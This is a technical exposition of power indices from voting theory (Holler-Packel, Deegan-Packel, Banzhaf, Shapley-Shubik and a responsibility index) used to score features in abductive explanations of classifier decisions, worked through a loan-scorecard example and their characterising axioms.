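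In 1982 Holler found a justification for his index in the work of the political theorist Brian Barry, who objected, much as Coleman had, to dividing up a coalition's value. Barry held that public policy is a public good, or a public bad. If a parliament brings back the death penalty, everyone who favours it is pleased, including people who did not vote with the majority, and one person's satisfaction does not reduce another's. Holler therefore credited every member of a minimal winning coalition with the coalition's full value. His index is also known as the public good index.

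Holler has his own reason for ignoring larger coalitions, based on the public-good argument. A surplus member can enjoy the policy without having helped to bring it about. Holler accepts that coalitions with surplus members form, but attributes this to luck, tradition or similar preferences rather than to power. Haradau and Napel (2007), in *The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index*, add that if joining a coalition has drawbacks, nobody will deliberately join one that would win without them. Holler and Packel supplied axioms for the index in 1983, which is why it carries both their names.

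The idea is much older than these papers. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the 1787 convention that drafted the United States Constitution, worried that large states would dominate the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. He published a pamphlet the next year with a rough attempt to measure their power. Felsenthal and Machover think his method is closest to Holler's count, although Riker had compared it to Banzhaf's index and Straffin had compared it to Deegan and Packel's.

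Many authors divide Holler's counts by their total, which is 15 on the scorecard, so that they add up to 1. Holler says the denominator only standardises the scores, but Freixas and Pons show that the same numbers also come from a model in which the members share a prize. The model keeps Deegan and Packel's equal split but makes a coalition's probability proportional to its size. On the scorecard, AB then forms with probability 2/15, each three-member coalition with probability 3/15, and BCDE with probability 4/15. A gets half the prize when AB forms and a third when ACD, ACE or ADE does, so its expected share is 1/15 + 3/15 = 4/15. Larger coalitions divide the prize among more members but form more often, so each coalition adds the same 1/15 to the expected share of each of its members.

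Someone who uses the normalised counts therefore need not believe that the prize is a public good. Freixas and Pons also try the opposite assumption, that small coalitions are more likely because they are easier to form and more stable. Each coalition then contributes in proportion to 1/|M|². On the scorecard, this ranks B above C, whereas Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel both rank C higher. The analyst has to choose how steeply to discount large coalitions, because neither established index determines the right discount.

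### What the count adds to and leaves out of a Banzhaf score

Haradau and Napel prove that a player's count also equals the number of minimal winning coalitions in the full game minus the number left when the player is removed. Of the scorecard's five AXps, only BCDE remains if A must be left free, so A's count is 5 − 1 = 4. The unnormalised Deegan-Packel sum works the same way, with each AXp worth 1/|M|. The five AXps are worth 1.75 in total and BCDE is worth 0.25, so A's sum is 1.5.

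The link to Banzhaf scores is just as simple. Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, gives a formula that the economist Mika Widgrén proved in 2002:

normalised Banzhaf = (1 − π) × normalised Holler-Packel + π × ε.

Here π is the proportion of all swings that occur in winning coalitions that are not minimal, and ε is the player's share of those swings. On the scorecard π is 10/25, or 0.4, and A has seven of those ten swings. A's normalised Banzhaf score is therefore 0.6 × 4/15 + 0.4 × 7/10 = 0.16 + 0.28 = 0.44, as before. The two parts are 0.08 and 0.12 for B, and 0.12 and zero for C. Most of A's and B's Banzhaf credit comes from coalitions that the Holler-Packel index excludes.

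The two normalised indices agree if ε equals the normalised Holler-Packel score for every player, as with the applicant who meets only A and C. The refusal has a single AXp, BDE, and the larger winning coalitions only add A, C or both to it. B, D and E therefore each have a third of the swings, both in BDE and in the larger coalitions. Each has a Holler-Packel count of 1 and a Deegan-Packel score of 1/3, and A and C get nothing, so all four indices give the same result once normalised.

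### Three ways to scale the scores

Papers scale these indices differently. Biradar and colleagues leave both as raw totals, while Létoffé and colleagues divide both by the number of AXps. Voting theorists usually divide the Deegan-Packel sum by the number of minimal winning coalitions and the Holler-Packel count by the total number of memberships in those coalitions.

| Score on the scorecard | A | B | C, D, E (each) | Total |
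|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel, raw count | 4 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Holler-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Holler-Packel, divided by total memberships | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel, raw sum | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.917 | 5 |
| Deegan-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 1 |

Deegan-Packel splits a credit of 1 among the members of each AXp, however many there are, so dividing the scores by the number of AXps makes them add up to 1. Holler-Packel gives every member of an AXp a credit of 1, so the same division makes the scores add up to the average size of an AXp, which is 3 on the scorecard.

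As with Banzhaf scores, the scale does not affect how features compare within one decision, but it does affect comparisons between decisions. Suppose the lender again raises the threshold from 51 points to 100, so that ABCDE is the only AXp. Condition C changes as follows:

| Score of condition C | Threshold 51 | Threshold 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel, raw count | 3 | 1 | falls |
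| Holler-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 0.60 | 1 | rises |
| Holler-Packel, divided by total memberships | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| Deegan-Packel, raw sum | 0.917 | 0.20 | falls |
| Deegan-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 0.183 | 0.20 | rises |

An analyst could use the same index to report that C has become less important, more important or neither. The raw count falls because fewer AXps explain the approval. The proportion of AXps that contain C rises because every AXp now contains it. C's share of the memberships does not change because C had three out of 15 before and has one out of five now.

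An advantage of raw totals is that a feature's score depends only on the AXps that contain it. If the lender also approved anyone who had banked there for ten years, and the applicant qualified, the new condition would be an AXp by itself. A's raw count would still be 4, but the proportion of AXps containing A would drop from 4/5 to 4/6, even though those AXps had not changed.

The drawback is that raw totals can become enormous. If approval requires any 51 of 101 equally weighted conditions, and the applicant meets them all, each condition belongs to about 10²⁹ AXps. If approval requires all 101, each belongs to one. As proportions of all AXps, these totals become 0.505 and 1, which are much easier to read. The proportion rises between the two cases, while the Banzhaf index falls from 0.08 to practically zero. When all 101 conditions are required, each is in the only AXp, but a random coalition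 of the others almost never includes all 100, so adding the last condition almost never secures approval.

### From "hit rate" to formal feature attribution

Biradar and colleagues trace the count's use in explanations to the 2020 paper on naive Bayes classifiers by Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, who used it as a rule of thumb under a different name, the "hit rate".

In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) defined the *formal feature attribution* (FFA) of a feature as the proportion of a decision's AXps that contain it. They did so because one decision can have many AXps, and a user who receives only one cannot tell which features matter most or whether a different AXp would have been more helpful. They recommend FFA partly because a person with no technical training can understand a percentage of explanations.

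Their example is a model that predicts whether someone earns less than $50,000 a year. It adds the outputs of three small decision trees and predicts the lower income when the total is negative. For a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales for 40 hours a week or less, the total is −0.4073. This prediction has two AXps, {education, hours} and {education, marital status}. Education therefore has an FFA of 1, hours and marital status have 0.5 each, and the other features have 0.

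In one of these cases, the prediction barely holds. With education and hours fixed, the least favourable values of the other features raise the total to −0.0010. An AXp counts in full however narrow its margin, because a set of features is either sufficient or not.

Yu and colleagues compared these scores with those of SHAP and of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input being explained. Neither method ranked education first, and both gave some credit to the man's relationship status, which is in neither AXp and cannot affect the prediction once education and hours are fixed.

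A feature that appears in several AXps of two features each should arguably count for more than one that appears in equally many AXps of ten. Their *weighted* FFA accounts for this by giving each AXp a weight of one divided by its size. A feature's score is the total weight of the AXps that contain it, divided by the number of all AXps. In the income example, education scores 0.5 and hours and marital status score 0.25 each.

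The weights don't change the order there, but the loan applicant with three separate grounds for approval shows why someone might want them. The AXps are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Each feature appears in one of the three AXps, so FFA gives each 1/3. Weighted FFA gives 1/3 each to credit score and bank balance, and 1/6 each to age and purpose. Credit score then ranks above age, as Biradar and colleagues suggested it should.

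A feature's FFA alone does not determine its weighted score, since age and the credit score have the same FFA but different weighted scores. Yu and colleagues describe the two scales as convertible, but their conversion is between totals. The FFA scores of all the features add up to the average size of an AXp, and the weighted scores add up to 1.

Biradar and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time and published their work at the AAAI conference in March 2024. They recognised FFA as the Holler-Packel index and weighted FFA as the Deegan-Packel index, and also proved that each is the only score with a particular set of properties. Their versions differ from FFA and weighted FFA only in scale, because they do not divide by the number of AXps. For the approved scorecard applicant, the FFA scores are 0.80, 0.40 and 0.60, while their scores would be 4, 2 and 3.

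The two indices have been used mostly in research on AXps. In August 2026, Naudot and colleagues wrote a general guide to power indices for explanations. It covers four scores for single features: the effect of removing the feature, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, and the Owen value, a form of the Shapley value for features that come in groups. It includes neither Deegan-Packel nor Holler-Packel.

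### The responsibility index

Biradar and colleagues also proposed a score that does not count AXps at all. The *responsibility index* of a feature is one divided by the size of the smallest AXp that contains it, or zero if no AXp does:

ρᵢ = 1 / (size of the smallest AXp that contains i).

On the scorecard, A and B each get 1/2 because the smallest AXp containing either of them is AB, which has two members. The smallest AXps containing C, D or E have three members, so those conditions get 1/3 each. A belongs to four AXps and B to only two, but this doesn't affect their scores. For the loan applicant, credit score and bank balance each get 1, and age and purpose each get 1/2.

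The name comes from the *degree of responsibility*, which Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined in 2004 to measure how far one cause among several is responsible for an outcome. Their measure is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote made the difference, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

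The responsibility index keeps this form but counts the features an analyst has to fix, starting with none fixed. Let k be the smallest number of other features that must be fixed before fixing this one guarantees the decision. For C on the scorecard, k is 2, because once A and D are fixed, fixing C guarantees the decision. Chockler and Halpern instead start from what actually happened and count changes to it. The approved applicant meets all five conditions, and if A failed, the score would be 65 and approval would depend on C. That takes one change, so C's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Every other condition also gets 1/2, since each belongs to a CXp with two members. The original measure therefore does not separate the conditions on this card, while the version based on AXps places A and B above the rest.

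The responsibility index always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no normalising. Adding AXps changes a feature's score only if one of them contains the feature and is smaller than every earlier AXp that does. When the lender raises the threshold to 100 points, the scores of all five conditions drop to 1/5. These properties make scores from different decisions easy to compare, but each score reflects only the shortest AXp containing the feature.

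Philosophers and game theorists had already considered Holler's count as a measure of causation. Holler discusses a case from Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees in which five people may have polluted a lake. The first can ruin it alone, any three of the other four can ruin it together, and all five act. The first person belongs to one minimal winning coalition and each of the others to three, so their shares of causation are 1/13 and 3/13. Braham and van Hees found this questionable because the first person can do alone whatever the others do together. They preferred to count every sufficient set in which a person is necessary, which gives the normalised Banzhaf index of 11/23 for the first person and 3/23 for each of the others. The responsibility index would give the first person 1 and each of the others 1/3.

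Holler replied that the count depends on the question. To keep the lake clean, the first person and at least two of the others must not pollute it. Six minimal groups meet this condition. The first person belongs to all six and each of the others to three, which gives shares of 1/3 and 1/6, while the Banzhaf scores do not change. The groups that can keep the lake clean correspond to CXps, so an analyst who counts CXps instead of AXps can expect similar shifts. On the scorecard, A and B belong to four CXps each, and C, D and E to three each.

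## The axioms that single out each index

Game theorists usually defend an index by listing conditions, called axioms, and proving that only that index meets them all. An analyst can then choose between axioms instead of formulas. The four indices share two axioms. *Symmetry* requires equal scores for interchangeable features, which can replace each other in any set without changing whether the set is sufficient. C, D and E are interchangeable on the scorecard. The *null player* axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that belongs to no AXp.

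Many other formulas meet both axioms, such as giving every relevant feature a score of 1 or squaring every Banzhaf score. Separating the indices takes two more axioms, one about what the scores add up to and one about how they behave when two games are combined. *Mergeable weighted majority games and characterizations of some power indices* (Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and Mosquera, 2024) notes that the classic theorems for the normalised Shapley-Shubik, Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices differ only in the axiom about combining games.

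### Decisions with a single abductive explanation

The proofs build on decisions that have only one AXp. Suppose it contains t of the n features. The features outside it are null players and score zero. The t features inside it are interchangeable and have equal scores, so the total determines every score.

*Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set, which is 1 in a sufficiency game. Each feature in the AXp then gets 1/t. For Banzhaf, the required total is the number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Each feature in the AXp is critical in all 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ sets that contain the AXp, so it gets 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. For the raw Holler-Packel count, the total is t and each feature gets 1. These formulas give the scores found earlier for the refused applicant whose only AXp is BDE.

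Most decisions have several AXps, and an axiom about combining games extends these scores to them.

### Transfer

Shapley's theorem of 1953 used *additivity*: if one game's values are the sums of two other games' values, its scores must be the sums of their scores. This does not work for simple games, because a coalition that wins in both would have a value of 2. In 1975 Pradeep Dubey replaced additivity with *transfer*. Given two games v and w with the same players, let v ∨ w be the game in which a coalition wins if it wins in at least one of them, and v ∧ w the game in which it must win in both. An index f satisfies transfer if

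f(v ∨ w) + f(v ∧ w) = f(v) + f(w).

For a two-feature example, take an applicant who has a job and a guarantor, and four lenders with different rules:

| The lender requires | AXps | Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf (job, guarantor) | Holler-Packel count (job, guarantor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a job | {job} | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| a guarantor | {guarantor} | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| either | {job}, {guarantor} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
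| both | {job, guarantor} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |

Under Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf, each feature's scores add up to 1 over the top two rows and 1 over the bottom two, as transfer requires. The Holler-Packel counts add up to 1 over the top two rows and 2 over the bottom two, so they violate transfer.

Deegan-Packel scores that sum to 1 would pass this test, but only because there are two features. Abe (2026) observes in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* that efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom already determine every score when there are only two. With three features, let v have the single AXp {1, 2} and w the single AXp {1, 3}. Both indices give feature 1 a score of 1/2 in each game, for a total of 1. In the combined games, Deegan-Packel gives it 1/2 and 1/3, for a total of only 5/6, while Shapley-Shubik gives it 2/3 and 1/3, which still total 1.

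An equivalent version of the axiom, which Abe takes from later work by Dubey and colleagues, is easier to interpret. If the same coalitions become winning in two different games, the scores must change by the same amount in both. Suppose the scorecard lender makes an exception for AC, which is one point short. A and C each gain a swing in AC. B, D and E each lose one, because ABC, ACD and ACE no longer depend on them. Banzhaf scores rise by 1/16 for A and C and fall by 1/16 for the others, while Shapley-Shubik scores rise by 1/20 for A and C and fall by 1/30 for the others. The changes would be the same in any five-feature game where AC was losing but became winning when any other feature was added.

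The effect on Holler-Packel counts depends on which AXps already exist. On the scorecard, the exception for AC replaces ACD and ACE, so C's count falls from 3 to 2. If the lender had instead required A, C and any one other condition, the same exception would have reduced C's count from 3 to 1.

To see why transfer leaves only one index, write it as f(v ∨ w) = f(v) + f(w) − f(v ∧ w). Any game is a combination, using ∨, of games with one AXp each. Joining two of these with ∧ produces another game with one AXp: AB and ACD, for example, give ABCD. Repeated use of the rule therefore reduces any game to games with one AXp, a step that *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (2016) also uses for a wider class of games. If each set below stands for the game in which it is the only AXp, the scorecard becomes

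AB + ACD + ACE + ADE + BCDE − ABCD − ABCE − ABDE − 2 × ACDE + ABCDE.

Feature A appears in every term except BCDE. Efficiency gives A a credit of 1/t for a term with t features, so its score is 1/2 + 3/3 − 3/4 − 2/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, the Shapley-Shubik index. Replacing efficiency with the total number of swings changes the credit to 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ and the score to 1/2 + 3/4 − 3/8 − 2/8 + 1/16 = 11/16, the Banzhaf index. Casajus and Takeng (2024) give both formulas for general cooperative games in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*.

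Dubey proved in 1975 that Shapley-Shubik is the only index that satisfies symmetry, null player, efficiency and transfer. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), Dubey and Shapley derived the Banzhaf index by replacing efficiency with the requirement that the players' scores sum to the total number of swings. Their axioms are a less persuasive argument for the index, because someone who does not already want to count swings has little reason to require that total.

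Normalising the Banzhaf index makes its scores sum to 1, but the normalised index no longer satisfies the transfer axiom. If it did, it would be identical to the Shapley-Shubik index by Dubey's theorem. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) attributes transfer only to the unnormalised version.

None of Dubey's axioms is redundant. Abe gives an index that fails only symmetry. It puts the players in a fixed order and gives half the credit to the pivot in that order and half to the pivot in the reverse order. With the scorecard order C, A, E, B, D, the pivots are E and A. Each gets 1/2, and C and D get nothing, although they are interchangeable with E. Abe's main result is that transfer can be weakened if the index must also be *self-dual*, meaning that it gives the same scores whether it is computed from the sets that secure a result or from those that can block it. Transfer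 then has to hold only between games without a veto player, which for a decision is a feature that belongs to every AXp.

### Mergeability

The axioms for Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel replace transfer with one that applies to fewer pairs of games. Two games v and w are *mergeable* if no minimal winning coalition of one contains a minimal winning coalition of the other. The AXps of v ∨ w are then the AXps of v together with those of w. If one lender requires a job and another requires a job and a guarantor, their rules are not mergeable. The combined rule has only one AXp, {job}, because {job, guarantor} is no longer minimal.

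For mergeable games, the Deegan-Packel axiom is

f(v ∨ w) = [m(v) f(v) + m(w) f(w)] / [m(v) + m(w)],

where m is the number of AXps. The Holler-Packel axiom has the same form, but m is the total number of memberships, so an AXp with three features counts three times. In the example with a job and a guarantor, the separate rules have one AXp with one feature each. Both axioms therefore average the scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) to give 1/2 for each feature.

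The axioms lead to different results when the AXps have different sizes. Suppose one lender approves anyone with a good credit score, and another approves anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education. Each rule has one AXp, so in the combined rule Deegan-Packel gives 1/2 to the credit score and 1/4 each to age and purpose. Holler-Packel gives the second rule twice the weight because its AXp has two members, so each of the three features gets 1/3.

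The uniqueness proofs build a decision by merging games with one AXp each, which is possible because no AXp of a decision contains another. In each of these games, efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom give each of the t features in the AXp a score of 1/t. Averaging these scores with equal weight for each AXp produces the Deegan-Packel index, as John Deegan and Edward Packel proved in 1978. If each AXp is instead weighted by its size, each of its features contributes 1 rather than 1/t. A feature's score is then the number of AXps that contain it, divided by the sum of these counts over all features. This is the normalised Holler-Packel index, whose uniqueness theorem Holler and Packel published in 1983.

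In the raw versions of the two indices, scores add when games merge, so their combining axioms are identical and only the required totals differ. Which axiom separates the two indices therefore depends on how an analyst scales them.

The mergeability axioms make no correction for sets that contain two AXps. For example, ABCD contains both AB and ACD. Transfer subtracts a term for this overlap, but mergeability does not, because ABCD is not itself an AXp.

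In *Axiomatizing the Public Good Index via merging and new arrival properties*, Mekuko and Moyouwou (2021) characterise Holler-Packel with a different set of axioms. They drop the null player axiom, mergeability and anonymity (the requirement that renaming the players does not affect their scores), and instead use two axioms, one about merging and one about the arrival of a new player.

### Treating two features as one

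Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, kept three of Dubey and Shapley's four axioms and replaced the fourth with a condition about merging players. These axioms justify the Banzhaf index without using swings. In the version of the condition later called *2-efficiency*, when two players merge and the rule for winning stays the same, the merged player's score must equal the sum of their separate scores.

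Suppose conditions D (a permanent contract) and E (full-time work) on the scorecard both describe employment. An analyst could treat them as a single feature, F, worth 30 points to this applicant. The game becomes [51; 35, 20, 15, 30], with AXps AB, AF and BCF.

| Score | D and E added together | F |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.233 | 0.250 |
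| Deegan-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 0.367 | 0.278 |
| Holler-Packel, raw count | 6 | 2 |
| Holler-Packel, divided by total memberships | 0.400 | 0.286 |
| Responsibility index | 0.667 | 0.500 |

Only the unnormalised Banzhaf score stays the same. The Holler-Packel count falls from six to two, because D and E each belonged to three AXps and F belongs only to AF and BCF. These replace ADE and BCDE, which each counted once for D and once for E. ACD and ACE disappear because the analyst can no longer fix only half of the employment attribute.

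The Banzhaf result holds in every game. For any set S of the other features, D can join S or S with E, and E can join S or S with D. When we add these four contributions, the values of S with D and S with E cancel, leaving twice the effect of adding both features to S. The merged game has half as many coalitions to average over, which accounts for the factor of two. Shapley-Shubik generally gives different weights to S and to S with one more feature, so those values do not cancel.

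Splitting an attribute can therefore raise or lower its apparent importance. On this card, encoding employment as two columns instead of one lowers its Shapley-Shubik score from 0.25 to 0.233 and triples its Holler-Packel count. If the lender required all five conditions, the split would raise the Shapley-Shubik score from 1/4 to 2/5. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives the merged player's score as 1/(n − k + 1) when k of n players merge in a game that requires every player. The formula also holds for the normalised Banzhaf index. With all conditions required, employment's unnormalised Banzhaf score would be 1/8 whether it was encoded as one column or two.

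Normalisation can produce an odder result, where absorbing a heavier player gives a lower score than absorbing a lighter one. In a six-player example from the same paper, a player's normalised Banzhaf score is 0.40 after absorbing a player with weight 3, but about 0.41 after absorbing one with weight 2.

This protection applies only if both encodings allow the same inputs. Analysts often encode an attribute with three categories as three yes/no columns, exactly one of which is "yes". If the analyst lets the columns vary freely, inputs with two or three "yes" values enter the sufficiency test. Merging the columns then gives a different game from the one with the original attribute, and 2-efficiency does not cover that difference.

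The other features' scores can still change under this property. When D and E become F, the Banzhaf score of A falls from 11/16 to 10/16, that of C falls from 3/16 to 2/16, and that of B rises from 5/16 to 6/16. Employment, now a single feature, ties with B. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings of the features are not directly comparable, because each grouping defines a new game. That warning still applies here to every score except the merged pair's joint score.

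Lehrer proved that the Banzhaf index is the only one that satisfies 2-efficiency and gives the standard scores in games with two players. In sufficiency games, these are 1 and 0 if only one feature matters, and 1/2 each if both are necessary or either is enough. In a larger game, the scores of any two features must add up to the score they get when merged into one, in a game with one feature fewer. The sums for all pairs determine the individual scores. The scores in the smaller games are found in the same way, until only two features remain. On the scorecard, each pair from C, D and E has a joint score of 3/8, so each feature must have 3/16.

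Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value*, found that 2-efficiency and the *dummy player* axiom are enough to single out the Banzhaf value, even without symmetry. The dummy player axiom says that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount. Casajus had previously claimed that a longer list of axioms contained nothing redundant, and withdrew that claim in this paper. For simple games the paper adds another axiom, such as transfer, because of a counterexample in which the full set of players loses. This cannot happen in a sufficiency game.

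Casajus also points out that the conditions for Shapley and Banzhaf closely resemble each other. Efficiency keeps the total score the same when all the players merge into one, while 2-efficiency keeps the joint score of any two players the same when they merge. Merging features one pair at a time does not make Banzhaf scores add up to 1, because each merger can change the other features' scores. On the scorecard, merging D and E reduces the total from 1.5625 to 1.5.

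Efficiency and 2-efficiency now both appear in work on explaining models. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) lists 2-efficiency as an alternative to efficiency. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) recommends efficiency for dividing up a prediction, and 2-efficiency when players may form groups.

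### Axioms stated in terms of AXps

Biradar and colleagues instead wrote their axioms directly for explanations. Their central condition, *minimal monotonicity*, compares the same feature in two decisions, which may come from different models. If every AXp that contains the feature in the first decision is also an AXp in the second, the feature must score at least as high in the second. If the same AXps contain the feature in both decisions, its two scores must be equal, whatever other AXps exist.

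Their *C-efficiency* requires the scores to sum to a chosen quantity C, which may depend on the decision. Combined with symmetry, the null player axiom and minimal monotonicity, it leaves only the raw Holler-Packel count when C is the total number of feature memberships in AXps, and only the raw Deegan-Packel sum when C is the number of AXps. The objection to using total swings as an axiom also applies to total memberships, since that total is just the sum of the Holler-Packel counts. The Deegan-Packel total has a more natural interpretation, as one unit of credit for each explanation.

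The proof works upward from decisions with one AXp. Consider a decision whose AXps are AB, ACD, ACE and ADE. B appears only in AB, so by minimal monotonicity it has the same score as in a decision where AB is the only AXp, which is 1 under the Holler-Packel total. C appears in ACD and ACE, so it has the same score as in a decision with just those two AXps, which is 2. D and E also score 2 by the same argument. A appears in all four AXps, so minimal monotonicity can't reduce its case to a decision with fewer AXps. But the total is 11 and the other features have 7, which leaves 4 for A. If several features belonged to every AXp, symmetry would divide the remainder equally among them. The full scorecard has a fifth AXp, BCDE, which does not contain A, so A keeps its score of 4.

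*Characterizations of the Deegan–Packel and Johnston power indices* (2007) had already characterised the Deegan-Packel index with a monotonicity property. Biradar and colleagues state such a property for AXps and show that it covers both the Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices, with a different total for the feature scores in each case.

The responsibility index needs different axioms because it depends only on the size of the smallest AXp that contains a feature. *Minimum size monotonicity* requires that a feature's score not fall when its smallest AXp gets smaller, and not change when the size of that AXp stays the same. *Unit efficiency* gives a score of 1 to a feature that forms an AXp by itself. *Contraction* requires that when relevant features are merged into one, the new feature score no more than the old ones did together, and exactly as much if the old features form an AXp that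 is the smallest one for each of them.

F's responsibility score of 1/2 is below the combined 2/3 of D and E, as contraction allows. Merging A and B instead produces a feature that is sufficient alone and scores 1, the sum of their two scores of 1/2. The uniqueness proof also relies on merging. If the smallest AXp containing a feature has k members, the feature's score is the same as if that AXp were the only one. Merging all k members gives a single feature that scores 1, so by contraction and symmetry each member must have scored 1/k.

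### Why these scores cannot always sum to 1

Biradar and colleagues also proved that no score can satisfy minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null player axiom while always summing to 1. Two features are enough to show this. If {1} is the only AXp, feature 2 must get 0 by the null player axiom, so feature 1 must get 1. If {1} and {2} are both AXps, each feature must get 1/2 by symmetry. But the AXps that contain feature 1 are the same in both cases, so minimal monotonicity requires feature 1 to have the same score in both, which contradicts the scores of 1 and 1/2.

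The original proof uses four features. With {1, 2} as the only AXp, features 1 and 2 get 1/2 each. Adding {3, 4} as a second AXp cannot change those scores, and features 3 and 4 must also get 1/2 each, so the total is 2.

An analyst therefore has to choose between a fixed total and the stability of the raw Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel scores when unrelated AXps appear.

Shapley-Shubik has the fixed total but not the stability, since feature 1's score falls from 1 to 1/2 in the two-feature example. Biradar and colleagues' theorems exclude the index because it violates minimal monotonicity. They give a different reason for excluding the Shapley value from their framework, which is that its formula uses sets that are not AXps. The formula does use such sets, but the complete list of AXps determines every sufficient set, so the list is enough to calculate Shapley-Shubik scores for the sufficiency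 game. The Shapley value satisfies a different monotonicity condition, which the economist Peyton Young used in 1985: a player's score may not fall if none of that player's marginal contributions falls. In the example, once {2} becomes an AXp, feature 1 adds nothing when feature 2 is already present, so Young's condition allows feature 1's score to fall.

### Two apparent contradictions

The results of Létoffé and colleagues seem to conflict with this theorem. According to their table of properties, Shapley-Shubik scores for the sufficiency game sum to 1 and satisfy symmetry, minimal monotonicity and the null player axiom (which they call "dummy player"). Biradar and colleagues proved that these four conditions are incompatible.

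The papers use "minimal monotonicity" for different conditions. Létoffé and colleagues require that, within one decision, feature j score at least as high as feature i if every AXp that contains i also contains j. In the income prediction with AXps {education, hours} and {education, marital status}, education must therefore score at least as high as hours. The condition doesn't restrict how a feature's score changes between decisions. In the two-feature example, feature 1 can score 1 in one decision and 1/2 in the other without violating it, so both results are correct.

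Symmetry is the other source of apparent conflict. The same table marks Deegan-Packel, Holler-Packel and the responsibility index as violating it, although every theorem above about these indices includes symmetry among their properties. Létoffé and colleagues' general formulas take two inputs, the AXps of a classifier and a value function that need not be the one that produced those AXps. Their counterexample changes the value function but not the AXps.

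The classifier in the counterexample has two yes/no features and returns the value of the first, so the only AXp is {1}. The value function gives 1 to a set if adding a missing feature, whichever one it is, would make the set sufficient. The sets {1} and {2} both have a value of 1 because adding the other feature gives {1, 2}, which is sufficient. The empty set has a value of 0 because adding feature 2 to it is not enough. The two features are therefore interchangeable in the value function, but the formulas still add up credit over the AXp {1}, so feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

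Deegan and Packel's definition uses the minimal winning coalitions of the game itself. Under this value function, those are {1} and {2}, so each feature gets 1/2. The violation cannot occur in the sufficiency game, where the AXps and the value function always match.

The same separation explains why the table lists Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel as satisfying additivity. If the AXps stay fixed while the value function varies, the formulas are sums of differences in value, so the scores add. Additivity in this sense does not imply transfer, because the four games in the transfer equation have different AXps.

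### Which index satisfies which axiom

All scores in the table satisfy symmetry and the null player axiom in the sufficiency game. The last column uses Biradar and colleagues' definition of minimal monotonicity.

| Score | Total | Transfer | Score when mergeable games combine | Joint score survives merging two features | Minimal monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 1 | yes | no such rule | no | no |
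| Banzhaf | swings / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | yes | no such rule | yes | no |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 1 | no | no such rule | no | no |
| Deegan-Packel, raw sum | number of AXps | no | sum | no | yes |
| Deegan-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 1 | no | average weighted by number of AXps | no | no |
| Holler-Packel, raw count | total memberships | no | sum | no | yes |
| Holler-Packel, divided by number of AXps | average AXp size | no | average weighted by number of AXps | no | no |
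| Holler-Packel, divided by total memberships | 1 | no | average weighted by memberships | no | no |
| Responsibility index | varies | no | larger of the two scores | no, but never rises | yes |

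## Decisions on which the indices rank features differently

The applicant on the scorecard earned 20 points for condition B and 15 for condition C. Whether B mattered more than C to the approval depends on the index:

| Score | A (35 points) | B (20 points) | C, D, E (15 points each) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 | A, B, C |
| Banzhaf | 0.688 | 0.313 | 0.188 | A, B, C |
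| Deegan-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.183 | A, C, B |
| Holler-Packel, raw count | 4 | 2 | 3 | A, C, B |
| Responsibility index | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | A and B tied, then C |

Rescaling the scores does not change these orders.

### How a condition with fewer points can score higher

In voting theory, player i is *at least as desirable* as player j if, for every coalition S that contains neither, S with i wins whenever S with j wins. *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* (2026) credits this definition to Isbell (1958) and to Maschler and Peleg (1966). On the scorecard, B is strictly more desirable than C. Replacing C with B adds five points, so every sufficient set stays sufficient, and AC, which is one point short, becomes the sufficient set AB.

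An index satisfies *local monotonicity* if, in a weighted game, a player never scores less than one with a smaller weight. In *The cost of getting local monotonicity*, Freixas and Kurz (2014) derive this from a more general requirement, *dominance*, under which a more desirable player never scores less than a less desirable one. Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf satisfy both conditions, while Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel satisfy neither.

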